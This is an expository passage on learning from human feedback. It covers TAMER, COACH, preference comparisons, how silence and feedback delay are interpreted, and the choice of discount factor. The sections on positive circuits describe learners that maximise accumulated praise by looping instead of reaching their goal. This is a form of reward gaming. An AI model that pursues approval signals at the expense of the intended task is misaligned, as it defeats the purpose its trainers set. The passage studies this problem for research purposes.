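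Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared an average of about 66 lines, while Knox and Stone could get Sarsa(λ) to clear only about 30 after hundreds of games. Methods that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. In mountain car, 19 people trained TAMER. In the first five episodes, TAMER did better than a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned for long-run performance, and after that the two were comparable. The learners trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that version. All the trainers had practised beforehand, and the experimenters told them which score to aim for, so the results show what TAMER can do when the trainer's goal is clear.

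*Deep TAMER* replaced the linear model with a neural network that could learn from video game images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *Deep TAMER*, used a separate error for each recent action:

loss = c·(Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The credit c now sets how strongly the press counts for each action, but every action with some credit has the full h as its target. If the trainer kept giving one press for the same four actions, the linear model above would settle at about 0.23, 1.15, 1.15 and 0.23, whereas Deep TAMER's loss would be lowest with a prediction of 1 for all four. Deep TAMER can distinguish the action the trainer liked from its neighbours only by using other reactions in which those actions occur separately. A wider assumed range of delays makes the problem worse, and Warnell and colleagues used 0.2 to 4 seconds.

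Deep TAMER used 15 minutes of human feedback to train a program that outscored people at the Atari game *Bowling*. Conventional deep reinforcement learning had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Deep TAMER stores the trainer's reactions and trains on them repeatedly, so it learns more from each key press, but this assumes that the trainer's opinion hasn't changed.

Both versions discard the task's own reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies them as "reward replacement". Discarding the task's reward makes sense when nobody can write one down, but it leaves the learner with no other signal to correct the trainer's mistakes.

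### Delayed, missing and misread feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, kept both sources of reward. Their learner has two neural networks. One estimates Q from the task's reward using deep Q-learning (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning that makes temporal-difference updates. The other predicts human reward as Deep TAMER does, without such updates. The learner picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

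α_Q·Q(s, a) + α_H·Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but α_H shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. Human reward guides early exploration, and the task's reward eventually dominates.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the method under controlled conditions with simulated trainers. In an 8 × 8 maze, the trainer gave +1 when the learner moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The maze's own reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 per step. In the tests with delay, 30% of reactions arrived on time, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. The methods that allowed for delay gave all three cases equal probability, so their model of the delay was wrong, as it probably would be with a real person.

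Simply adding the feedback to the maze's reward worked better than plain DQN when there was no delay, but only about as well once the delay was introduced. Ignoring the delay mainly removed the feedback's benefit in this experiment, although Arakawa and colleagues write that it can make feedback's effect "negative". The damage could be greater in tasks where successive actions deserve opposite reactions. In a maze, a move towards the goal often follows another, so feedback that is one step late may still have the right sign.

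Less frequent feedback slowed every method that learned from feedback, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When feedback stopped altogether after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task's reward. The pattern was the same in a second game, in which a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. DQN-TAMER was the most robust method overall, but its advantage depends on having a reliable task reward, which a system that learns only from approval lacks.

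Arakawa and colleagues also replaced the keys with a camera. A small robot car drove through a physical maze while a neural network classified the watcher's facial expression. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign of the reaction wrong about 15% of the time. The paper reports that the robot learned well anyway, but gives no learning figures for this demonstration.

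The learner can probably tolerate some such errors. If 15% of reactions have their sign flipped at random, an action that always deserves +1 receives an average reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and one that always deserves −1 receives −0.7. The better action still has the higher average, although the learner needs more reactions to detect the difference. Errors that depend on the action do more harm. If a watcher frowns in concentration whenever the robot attempts a difficult but correct turn, the robot would learn to avoid that turn.

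People's facial expressions also change in response to things other than the robot, such as a joke or a phone message. With a key press, the software can at least assume that the person meant to give feedback. Tone of voice, gestures and the emoji people leave under a chatbot's reply raise the same difficulty to different degrees. They take little or no extra effort from the person, but the software has to infer both the person's judgment and what it refers to.

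### What silence means

Since silence can come from an indifferent, a satisfied or an absent trainer, any fixed way of handling it will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for an action and the trainer doesn't react the next ten times the program takes it. If the software treats silence as zero reward and uses α = 0.2, the prediction falls to about 0.06. If it ignores silence, the prediction stays at 0.6. The original TAMER ignores silence because the trainer may be inattentive or already satisfied. In the Tetris experiment, for example, most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, explaining that they didn't think they could make the program play any better.

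Ignoring silence loses a different kind of information, which is how often the trainer praises each action. If a trainer praises one action every time and another only once in four times, a model that ignores silence predicts 1 for both, while a model that counts silence as zero predicts 1 and 0.25.

Silence can also be a deliberate signal. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that people give feedback in different ways. Some trainers mostly praise correct actions and stay silent after mistakes, while others mostly scold mistakes and stay silent after correct actions. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and scolds 10% of wrong ones. She is then silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner starts out assuming that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence lowers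 the probability that it is right to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If the trainer instead scolds 80% of wrong actions and praises 10% of correct ones, silence raises that probability to about 82%.

No fixed number for silence would suit both of these trainers. *Learning Something from Nothing* therefore argues that learners should treat feedback, including its absence, as a category rather than a quantity. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents two algorithms that do this. They use each reaction as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wants, given her way of teaching, rather than summing rewards or making temporal-difference updates. The paper's user studies indicate that interpreting silence correctly can speed up learning considerably. But a trainer who has left provides no evidence about any action, so the learner must also allow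 for the possibility that nobody is watching.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Even when people react, their scores may not mean the same thing from one moment to the next. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded clips of behaviour, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's programmed reward. Some of this variation may be inconsistency and some may reflect qualities that the programmed reward ignores, but the two can't be told apart from the ratings alone.

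Asking which of two clips is better avoids the need for a stable scale. To turn the answers into a reward, designers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that a model predicts over clip A. The model's probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the probability is e²/(e² + e), about 0.73. It depends only on the difference between the two sums.

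Training makes the choices that people made more probable. The loss for each comparison is −log P of the clip chosen, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. If she picks A, gradient descent raises R(A) and lowers R(B) in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the sums were adjusted directly, a step size of 0.5 would change them to about 2.13 and 0.87, and the probability of choosing A would rise to 0.78. This is again an ordinary prediction error, and the update uses no estimate of a later state's value.

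The formula measures how strongly people prefer A by how consistently they choose it. A 73% majority for A corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If everyone always picks A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whether A is slightly or vastly better. The fitted rewards therefore reflect the consistency of people's choices at least as much as the importance of those choices.

Paul Christiano and colleagues combined this approach with deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Most later systems that train neural reward models on clips of behaviour follow its design. People compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, a neural network learned to predict reward from their choices, and a reinforcement learner trained on the predicted rewards. All three processes ran at the same time, so people were always judging fairly recent behaviour. The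 reward model didn't use temporal-difference learning, but the actor-critic method that trained the Atari policies did, since its critic bootstrapped from its own value estimates.

Comparisons largely remove the problem of reaction time, because the person answers after watching both clips. But each answer covers a whole clip, so the model has to infer from many comparisons which moments deserved credit. The method also needs far more experience than TAMER. Warnell and colleagues put it at around 10 million simulated time steps, run in the background while people answered, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER. Collecting that much experience is impractical for a robot without a simulator.

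Collecting comparisons also takes time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a display that lets people compare many behaviours at once. Expert users expressed 86.7% more preferences with it than with ordinary pairs in the same time, and the resulting policies were better in seven of ten sessions. The evidence for better policies is weak, because even if neither display had an advantage, the new one would produce the better policies in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

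Researchers can also collect scores and convert them into comparisons afterwards. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) did this with recordings of 50 people who had given continuous scores from −1 to 1 while a program learned three games: *Bowling*, *Find Treasure* and *Hide and Seek*. Very similar clips from different times in a session had received very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing standards, since a trainer may reward any exploration at first and later expect the program to reach the goal. Inattention could produce a similar pattern.

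The method compares two scores only if the same person gave them within the same five-second window. Each window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. Suppose a trainer scores two moves 0.6 and 0.2 early on, then scores equivalent moves 0.1 and −0.3 once her standards have risen. A model trained on the raw scores would have to fit both 0.6 and 0.1 to the same move, whereas the two comparisons give the same preference. However, no pair directly compares early behaviour with late behaviour, so the model has to connect them through moves that recur.

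After the people left, the program kept training for up to 50 minutes with the reward model in their place. It used an actor-critic method with temporal-difference updates. With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparison method beat a model trained on raw scores in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw-score model in *Find Treasure*. Comparisons within a short window can correct for changes in a trainer's standards, but not for inattention.

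### When raters disagree

Ji and Chen then combined the 50 people's judgements by keeping a separate reward model for each person and having the models vote on each pair of clips. If 30 models voted for A and 20 for B, the label would be 0.6 rather than a simple win for A. A final reward model learned from these labels. It performed best with both groups of trainers, and in *Find Treasure* and *Hide and Seek* it beat rewards hand-written by experts. Graded labels also worked better than majority verdicts. A single model trained on everyone's pooled data did better in *Bowling* but worse in the two more complex games.

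Everyone understands the goals of these games, so someone who prefers a program that stands still to one that finds the treasure has probably made a mistake. Averaging removes such mistakes. But when people want different things, their disagreements may not be mistakes.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a label of 0.6 into a difference of about 0.41, whether 60% of people firmly prefer A or everyone slightly prefers it. Average scores hide disagreement in the same way. If half the raters give an action +1 and the other half give it −1, the average is 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent. Suppose 60% of raters give reply X a score of +1 and 40% give it −1, while everyone gives reply Y a score of 0.1. X averages 0.2, so a learner that maximises the average will always choose X over Y, even though 40% of raters dislike X and none dislike Y.

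The average also depends on how people use the scale. Someone who presses the praise key five times for every success counts five times as much as someone who presses once. Voting gives each person equal weight, including those who weren't paying attention. In Ji and Chen's experiment, the 15 people with the lowest test scores cast about 30% of the winning votes, in line with their share of the group.

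A designer can keep the separate models and record how far their predictions differ to show where people disagree. With enough data on each person, the learner could follow a different reward model for each user. But a standard temporal-difference (TD) update needs one number per step. If a single policy has to serve everyone, someone must decide how to weigh one person's approval against another's objection before the learner can calculate a TD error.

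## How far ahead a learner should add up approval

After converting people's reactions to numbers, the designer has to choose how many of them the learner should add together. The discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but designers using human reward have mostly chosen lower values. Of six earlier projects that Knox and Stone reviewed, five used discount factors of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.9. The sixth, the prosthesis controller, used γ = 0.99, but its time steps were so short that it also added up reward over only a moment. TAMER has the shortest horizon, with γ = 0. Knox and Stone attribute the success of these short horizons to the way people give praise.

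### People praise more than they scold

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers dragged a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. Sophie used Q-learning, a temporal-difference (TD) method, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive.

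A robot that improves earns more praise, so some of this surplus could reflect good behaviour. But Knox and Stone point out that 16 of the 18 teachers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was usually at its worst. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may give up on scolding because the robot doesn't visibly react to it, or that they may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement. Several teachers did say they thought it would learn better from positive feedback.

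Some of the praise was meant to guide the next action rather than judge past behaviour. Fifteen teachers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. Q-learning could not distinguish these hints from other rewards.

The same bias appears in data from TAMER, which makes no TD updates. Knox and Stone added up the rewards from 27 people who had taught it Tetris and 19 who had taught it mountain car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

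### Why a learner may avoid its goal

Suppose Kermitbot, the robot in the maze, can walk in a small circle. The trainer scolds some of the moves and praises others, and the average reward is r per step. If the robot keeps circling, its return is approximately r/(1 − γ), which is 50 when r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Reaching the water ends the episode, so the route to the water earns reward for only a limited number of steps. If that route's return is less than 50, a learner that maximises return will never take it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A positive circuit is a repeatable loop of behaviour that earns net positive reward each time round.

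The trainer could try to make the water more attractive by heavily praising the last move, the one into the water. Suppose the circle passes right beside the water, so the robot can either enter it or keep circling. If each key press gives one point, the trainer must press the key enough times for that move to earn more than the total future value of circling.

| γ | Value of circling at 0.5 per step | Presses needed for the last move |
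|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 51 |
| 1 | infinite | no number is enough |

Kermitbot's moves last 0.8 seconds. A keen trainer might manage six presses for one of them, but not 51.

The problem arises when rewards are generous and the task can end. Adding a positive constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task with γ below 1, but it favours longer episodes in an episodic task. Over T steps it adds c·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a 19-move episode gains about 17c, while an endless one gains 100c.

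Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the ranking of two routes. With γ = 1 and a reward of −1 per move, a 19-move route is worth −19 and a 30-move route −30, so the shorter one is better. Adding 1.5 to each reward leaves the trainer's relative judgements of the moves unchanged, but the totals become 9.5 and 15, so the longer route is better.

A time limit doesn't solve this. A learner that knows it has 100 moves can circle for most of them and enter the water just before time runs out.

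### Nineteen trainers' rewards in mountain car

Knox and Stone tested this idea in the mountain-car task with 19 people's reward models. They trained their Sarsa(λ) learner, which makes TD updates, for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. They stopped any episode that reached 400 steps and measured performance over the last 500 episodes.

Performance was best at low discount factors. At γ = 1, the learner had the worst possible score with all 19 models because the car never reached the top. At γ = 0.99, the car failed to reach the top with 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched learners trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each car cycled through roughly the same positions and speeds until time ran out.

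At γ = 1, these learners performed well at first, for a period that varied between models, and then quickly became as bad as possible at reaching the hilltop. Their performance on the task fell because further learning made them better at pursuing their objective.

However, the trainers had originally taught a myopic learner and may have adapted their feedback to it. A trainer who saw the car go round in circles might have stopped praising it. Testing this possibility required live training at each discount factor.

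### VI-TAMER

A live test also needed a learner that adapts quickly. If a far-sighted robot does badly, its designers need to know whether the discount factor is to blame or whether the robot hasn't yet found the behaviour that maximises its return. Knox and Stone therefore built VI-TAMER, the method behind Kermitbot, which runs four processes side by side:

1. When the trainer presses a key, the software shares the press among recent moves, as TAMER does.
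2. Once a move is too old to receive more credit, its total becomes a training example for the reward model, R̂(s, a).
3. Every 20 milliseconds, the software goes through all 30 cells and recalculates their values:
 V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s, a, s′)·V(s′)]
 Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next cells.
4. Every 0.8 seconds, the robot takes the action with the highest value of the expression in square brackets.

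The third process is value iteration, which makes no TD updates. After the reward model changes, the sweeps can carry the effect of praise at the water back to the starting cell before the robot's next move, whereas TD(0) would need 19 trips.

### The maze as an episodic task

In the first live experiment, reaching the water ended the episode. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to teach a robot with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They had usable data from 42 people, seven to ten per group. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

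Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with γ = 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but a comparison of groups of ten and eight could easily miss a moderate difference.

The reward data fit the explanation. Within each group, every trainer whose robot never reached the water had given a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any trainer whose robot did, although one would expect the failing robots to be scolded more. The ratio that separated failure from success was also lower at higher discount factors.

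Trainers adapted to some extent. At γ = 0 all of them gave more praise than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. The bias towards praise is therefore partly a response to the learner's behavior, and people can lose it when the robot doesn't respond to praise. Even so, the change was often not enough to get the robot to the water.

After training, Knox and Stone searched each of the 42 reward models for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who had punished more than they praised had still created such a loop, because praise only has to outweigh punishment within the loop. The count includes loops with a tiny surplus, which trap a robot at γ = 1 but may be harmless at 0.9. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how often robots get trapped.

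### Circuits without a surplus of praise

Two papers by another group suggest that subtracting each trainer's average reward wouldn't be enough to remove most circuits, because over-generous praise isn't their only cause. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and the fuller *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describe experiments in which people trained virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. The yard was a grid of nine tiles. Trainers responded to each move on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, no response and praise in between.

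In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move in the yard. Their feedback averaged near zero (−0.03) overall. But it rewarded a loop of six moves, in which a dog follows most of the path, turns off through the garden and returns to the start. The loop earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total.

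This happened because people judged each move separately. They praised moves along the path and scolded moves into the garden, and the praise outweighed the scolding. Ho and colleagues also identified a group of 16 people whose typical response to any step onto the path was praise, even when the dog was walking away from the house. This made it even easier for a dog to earn reward without going inside, because it could collect praise by pacing back and forth.

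For each person's feedback, Ho and colleagues also calculated what a reward-maximising dog would do. In 38 of the 39 cases, a dog with γ = 0.99 would return to a tile it had already visited. They repeated the experiment with 80 new people and different labels on the scale, and 71 produced at least one positive circuit.

People do reduce their praise as a learner improves, but slowly. In another experiment, 37 people taught a single dog that was programmed to improve. After two perfect days, its average total for walking the six-move loop was still +0.67. In a version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correct moves along the path still earned praise. The dog's behaviour was scripted in both versions, so these figures show how people react to steady progress, not how they would react to a dog that had begun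 to exploit them.

### Making the task continue

If the problem is that approval stops when the learner reaches the goal, a designer can let it continue. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with the continuing version of the task, so the value of entering the water included all the approval the robot could receive on its next trip.

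This time Knox and Stone had usable data from 107 trainers, and performance no longer declined as γ rose to 0.99. The robots did about equally well at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the 0.99 group had the highest proportion of complete successes. Knox and Stone describe this result as the first known success in learning far-sightedly from live human reward. The robots did worse at γ = 1, as one would expect in an endless task.

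The robots that received a higher proportion of praise no longer did worse. At discount factors up to 0.9 they did better, as one would normally expect when people praise good behaviour.

Making the task continuing removes the effect of a constant that the trainer adds to every reward, but the robot may still prefer to go in circles. When γ is close to 1, the learner in effect compares behaviours by their average reward per step. If the trainer gives 0.5 per step on the way to the water and 0.6 per step in a circle, the robot will circle.

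The feedback on the dogs suggests that the correct route usually brings more approval than walking in circles. After two perfect days, approval averaged about 0.11 per step on the six-move loop and roughly 0.65 for each correct move along the path. If entering the house brought about as much as a correct move, a dog that went in and then started again would collect far more than one that kept circling. Trainers who praise every step on the path are a harder case, because a dog could collect as much by pacing back and forth as by going inside.

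A designer could also remove the penalty for finishing by giving the final state a positive value. Setting it to the discounted value of starting again has the same effect as turning the task into a continuing one. Another option is to make all rewards negative, so that finishing prevents further losses. Knox and Stone reject this option because it would treat every ending as a success, including a crash.

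### What the far-sighted robots learned

Robots with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 did about equally well in the continuing maze, so a designer might choose the simpler one. Knox and Stone looked for a difference between them by changing the problem after training. They used only robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves.

The researchers first started each robot from ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it may never have visited. In the γ = 0.99 group, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells within 100 moves. Robots trained at lower discount factors did so less often. Part of the difference could be because the groups may not have visited those cells equally often during training.

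Then they blocked the usual route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 moves, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9.

A myopic robot learns which move the trainer liked in each cell. If that move becomes useless, the robot's reward model doesn't indicate why the trainer wanted it. A far-sighted robot estimates that the area around the water is valuable, so it can look for another way there. Still, more than half of the γ = 0.99 robots failed. People often reward each correct move instead of the destination, and this feedback describes a route even when the learner adds it up over a long horizon.

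The successful robots also had the map, which let them recalculate their values without further training. A TD learner without a map would need new experience to correct its old estimates.

### When updates stay close to the learner

VI-TAMER can sweep through every state in a task with 30 cells, but not in one with millions of states. Most reinforcement learners concentrate their updates on states they have just visited or could soon reach. Sarsa and Q-learning do this because they update their estimates from the steps they take.

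Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER to test whether the success would hold under this restriction. It repeatedly simulates routes of up to 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates the values only along those routes. A search method chooses the routes by balancing promising moves against ones it has rarely tried. Like VI-TAMER, aVI-TAMER uses the map and makes no TD updates, but its updates have the same local bias as those of Sarsa and Q-learning.

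In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, robots with full sweeps took an average of 93 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 272 for robots with local updates. Full sweeps made 4,800 updates per move, compared with a median of 589 for local updates. Knox and Stone doubt that the extra computation explains the gap, because searching exhaustively one move further ahead would require four times as many updates.

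They suspect that praise misleads the learner in a different way here. All values start at 0. Suppose the trainer's feedback in the first few cells averages 0.5 per move. The values of those cells rise, while cells the robot hasn't considered stay at 0 and look worse. The robot therefore stays in the first few cells, receives more praise there, and updates the same values again. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water, because the robot never makes them.

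With mountain car's usual programmed reward of −1 per step, starting value estimates at 0 has the opposite effect. The values of visited states fall below 0, so unvisited states look better and the learner explores.

If the designer starts all values high enough to make unfamiliar places attractive, the robot may explore everywhere and ignore its trainer for a long time, which would confuse and tire most people. Knox and Stone suggested starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but did not test this.

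A TD learner using Sarsa(λ) was tested in a continuing version of mountain car with the same 19 reward models. Making the task continuing helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and saved 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. Even so, performance was poor above 0.9. The best average result, at γ = 0.7, was only 8.4 steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

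A final maze experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the episode, so a trainer who gave only negative feedback would teach the robot to jump in. VI-TAMER again did better when the task was continuing. In the episodic version, robots with local updates reached the water more often than robots with full sweeps. Knox and Stone suspect that local updates, the weaker method, were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, improving an algorithm could make a robot worse at its task when the learning objective is wrong.

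### Choosing a horizon

In 2015, Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical systems and left far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to researchers. The case for myopia is strongest when a task ends at its goal and the learner adds up raw approval. The mountain-car models and the live maze experiment both support it, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on either task. The evidence that making a task continuing solves the problem is narrower. This approach worked very well in one small maze with a complete map, but much less well once the updates became local.

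Myopia makes extra work for the trainer and also prevents the robot from discovering a better route than the one she has in mind. It is reasonable for teaching a robot to turn towards a person, but it is a serious limitation when the trainer can recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it.

A moderate discount factor avoids some of these problems. At γ = 0.7, a reward five steps away counts for 17% of its full value, but a loop is worth only about 3.3 times its reward per step. Sophie used γ = 0.75, and 17 of the 18 people who taught it succeeded. That experiment used no other discount factor, so it shows only that a short horizon above zero can work with ordinary teachers.

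Ho and colleagues propose changing what the learner does with praise instead of how far ahead it adds it up. Like the algorithms that interpret a trainer's silence, their alternative learner treats each reaction as evidence about which behaviour she wants:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*) over all reactions

Here π* is the behaviour the trainer wants, h is the history so far, and fᵢ is the trainer's reaction to action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The learner makes no TD updates and doesn't try to collect praise, so a second lap of the yard only gives it more evidence that the moves along the path were right and those into the garden were wrong. Like a myopic learner, though, it has no reason to look for a better route than the trainer's, because it aims to reproduce the behaviour she wants.

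## Whether approval measures reward, value or improvement

Most learners, though not the one Ho and colleagues propose, treat a trainer's feedback as a number, so the designer has to decide what that number represents. A trainer who says "good" may mean that the step was worth something in itself (a reward), that it leads to a good outcome (a long-run value, Q), or that it was better than what the learner usually does (an advantage, A). Each needs a different update, and a learner built for one can fail badly on another.

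### What each reading does to the update

In the A-B-C chain, leaving C brings a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the learner can also give up in any state, which ends the episode with no reward. A perfectly consistent trainer watches it go on from each state and signals one of these quantities:

| What the trainer signals | Going on from A | Going on from B | Going on from C |
|---|---|---|---|
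| Reward for the step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-run value, if the learner makes no later mistakes | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Advantage, if the learner goes on half the time | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, if the learner always goes on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the trainer's signal, f, measures reward, the learner has to add it up over time, so f replaces the reward in the temporal-difference (TD) error. If f measures long-run value, it already includes that sum, so the learner should just move its estimate towards f, as TAMER does. With α = 0.5 and all estimates at 0, a learner that treats f as value raises its estimate for A to 0.405 after the first step out of A. A TD(0) learner that receives rewards can't raise A's estimate until the third pass.

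An advantage is already a difference from what the learner could expect, so the learner can use it to change the policy directly. An action becomes more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Using long-run values as rewards in the TD update counts future reward more than once, because the trainer has already included the final reward in all three signals and the learner then adds them together. The estimate for C settles at 1, which is correct. The estimate for B settles at 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, twice its true value, and the estimate for A settles at 0.81 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.43, three times its true value.

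This can also change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the learner can step back from B to A. The long-run value of that step is 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, since the learner could still turn round and finish. A learner that paces between A and B collects 0.81 and 0.73 in turn, for a return of about 7.7, compared with 2.43 for finishing. The trainer has created a positive circuit without making a mistake. This may partly explain why Ho and colleagues found such circuits in feedback that averaged close to zero.

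The opposite mistake is to treat rewards as long-run values. TAMER would then predict 0 for continuing from A or B, the same as for giving up, so it might never reach C.

### The same step, praised and scolded

A reward or a long-run value under the best behaviour depends only on the state and the action, while an advantage also depends on how the learner usually behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback also depends on the learner's usual behaviour.

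The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each person saw one of these behaviours for two episodes, and in the third episode every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings that the three groups gave the first step of the third episode.

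| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a dog perform badly praised the same step that the others punished. Their feedback therefore depended on the dog's policy, so a model like TAMER's can't capture it.

The results fit the advantage only loosely. A dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet people punished it. The advantage should be most negative for a good dog that gets worse, but the mean feedback for that dog was closer to zero than for the dog taking its usual detour, although the difference was not statistically significant. People may have been judging the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the behaviour they wanted.

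MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback based on advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior, is useful for teaching. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 2, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +3 when the learner almost always takes the worst one, and about −5 once the learner has adopted the best. A trainer can therefore praise a partly right action at first and criticize it later. Praise also fades as the learner masters a step. If going on from state C is worth 1 and not going on is worth 0, a learner that goes on with probability p has V(C) = p. The advantage of going on is then 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

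### COACH

An actor-critic changes its policy in proportion to the TD error, which averages out to the advantage if the critic's values are correct. If a person's feedback also measures the advantage, it can take the place of the TD error:

θ ← θ + β·f·∇log π(a|s; θ)

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy, and they built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on that finding. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior, so the person acts as the critic. It estimates no values and makes no TD updates, although its policy update comes from actor-critic methods, which usually do both.

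The update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here Q is the value under the learner's current policy, and v(s) can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. Such a quantity cancels out on average because action probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The trainer can therefore signal either Q or the advantage.

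A trainer's general generosity cancels out in the same way, but only on average, so in a short session, praising everything strengthens whatever the learner happened to do. The condition also requires the trainer to know how the learner would behave from then on, which she can only estimate by watching.

For robots that act quickly, COACH uses eligibility traces and a fixed delay of d steps:

e ← λ·e + ∇log π(a|s; θ), for the state and action d steps ago

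θ ← θ + β·f·e

COACH's eligibility trace records which changes to the policy parameters θ would have made recent actions more likely, so one press of the feedback button can strengthen or weaken a whole sequence of actions. COACH can keep several traces that fade at different rates and let the trainer choose between them.

### A robot trained with COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The feedback delay was set to six steps, about 0.2 seconds. Credit for earlier actions halved about every 0.45 seconds for +1 and −1, where λ was 0.95, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, where λ was 0.9999.

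COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but retreating when near. It failed to learn the two behaviours that the trainer taught in parts. One was alternating between the ball and a cylinder. The other was going to the cylinder by following the ball, for which the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence with +4.

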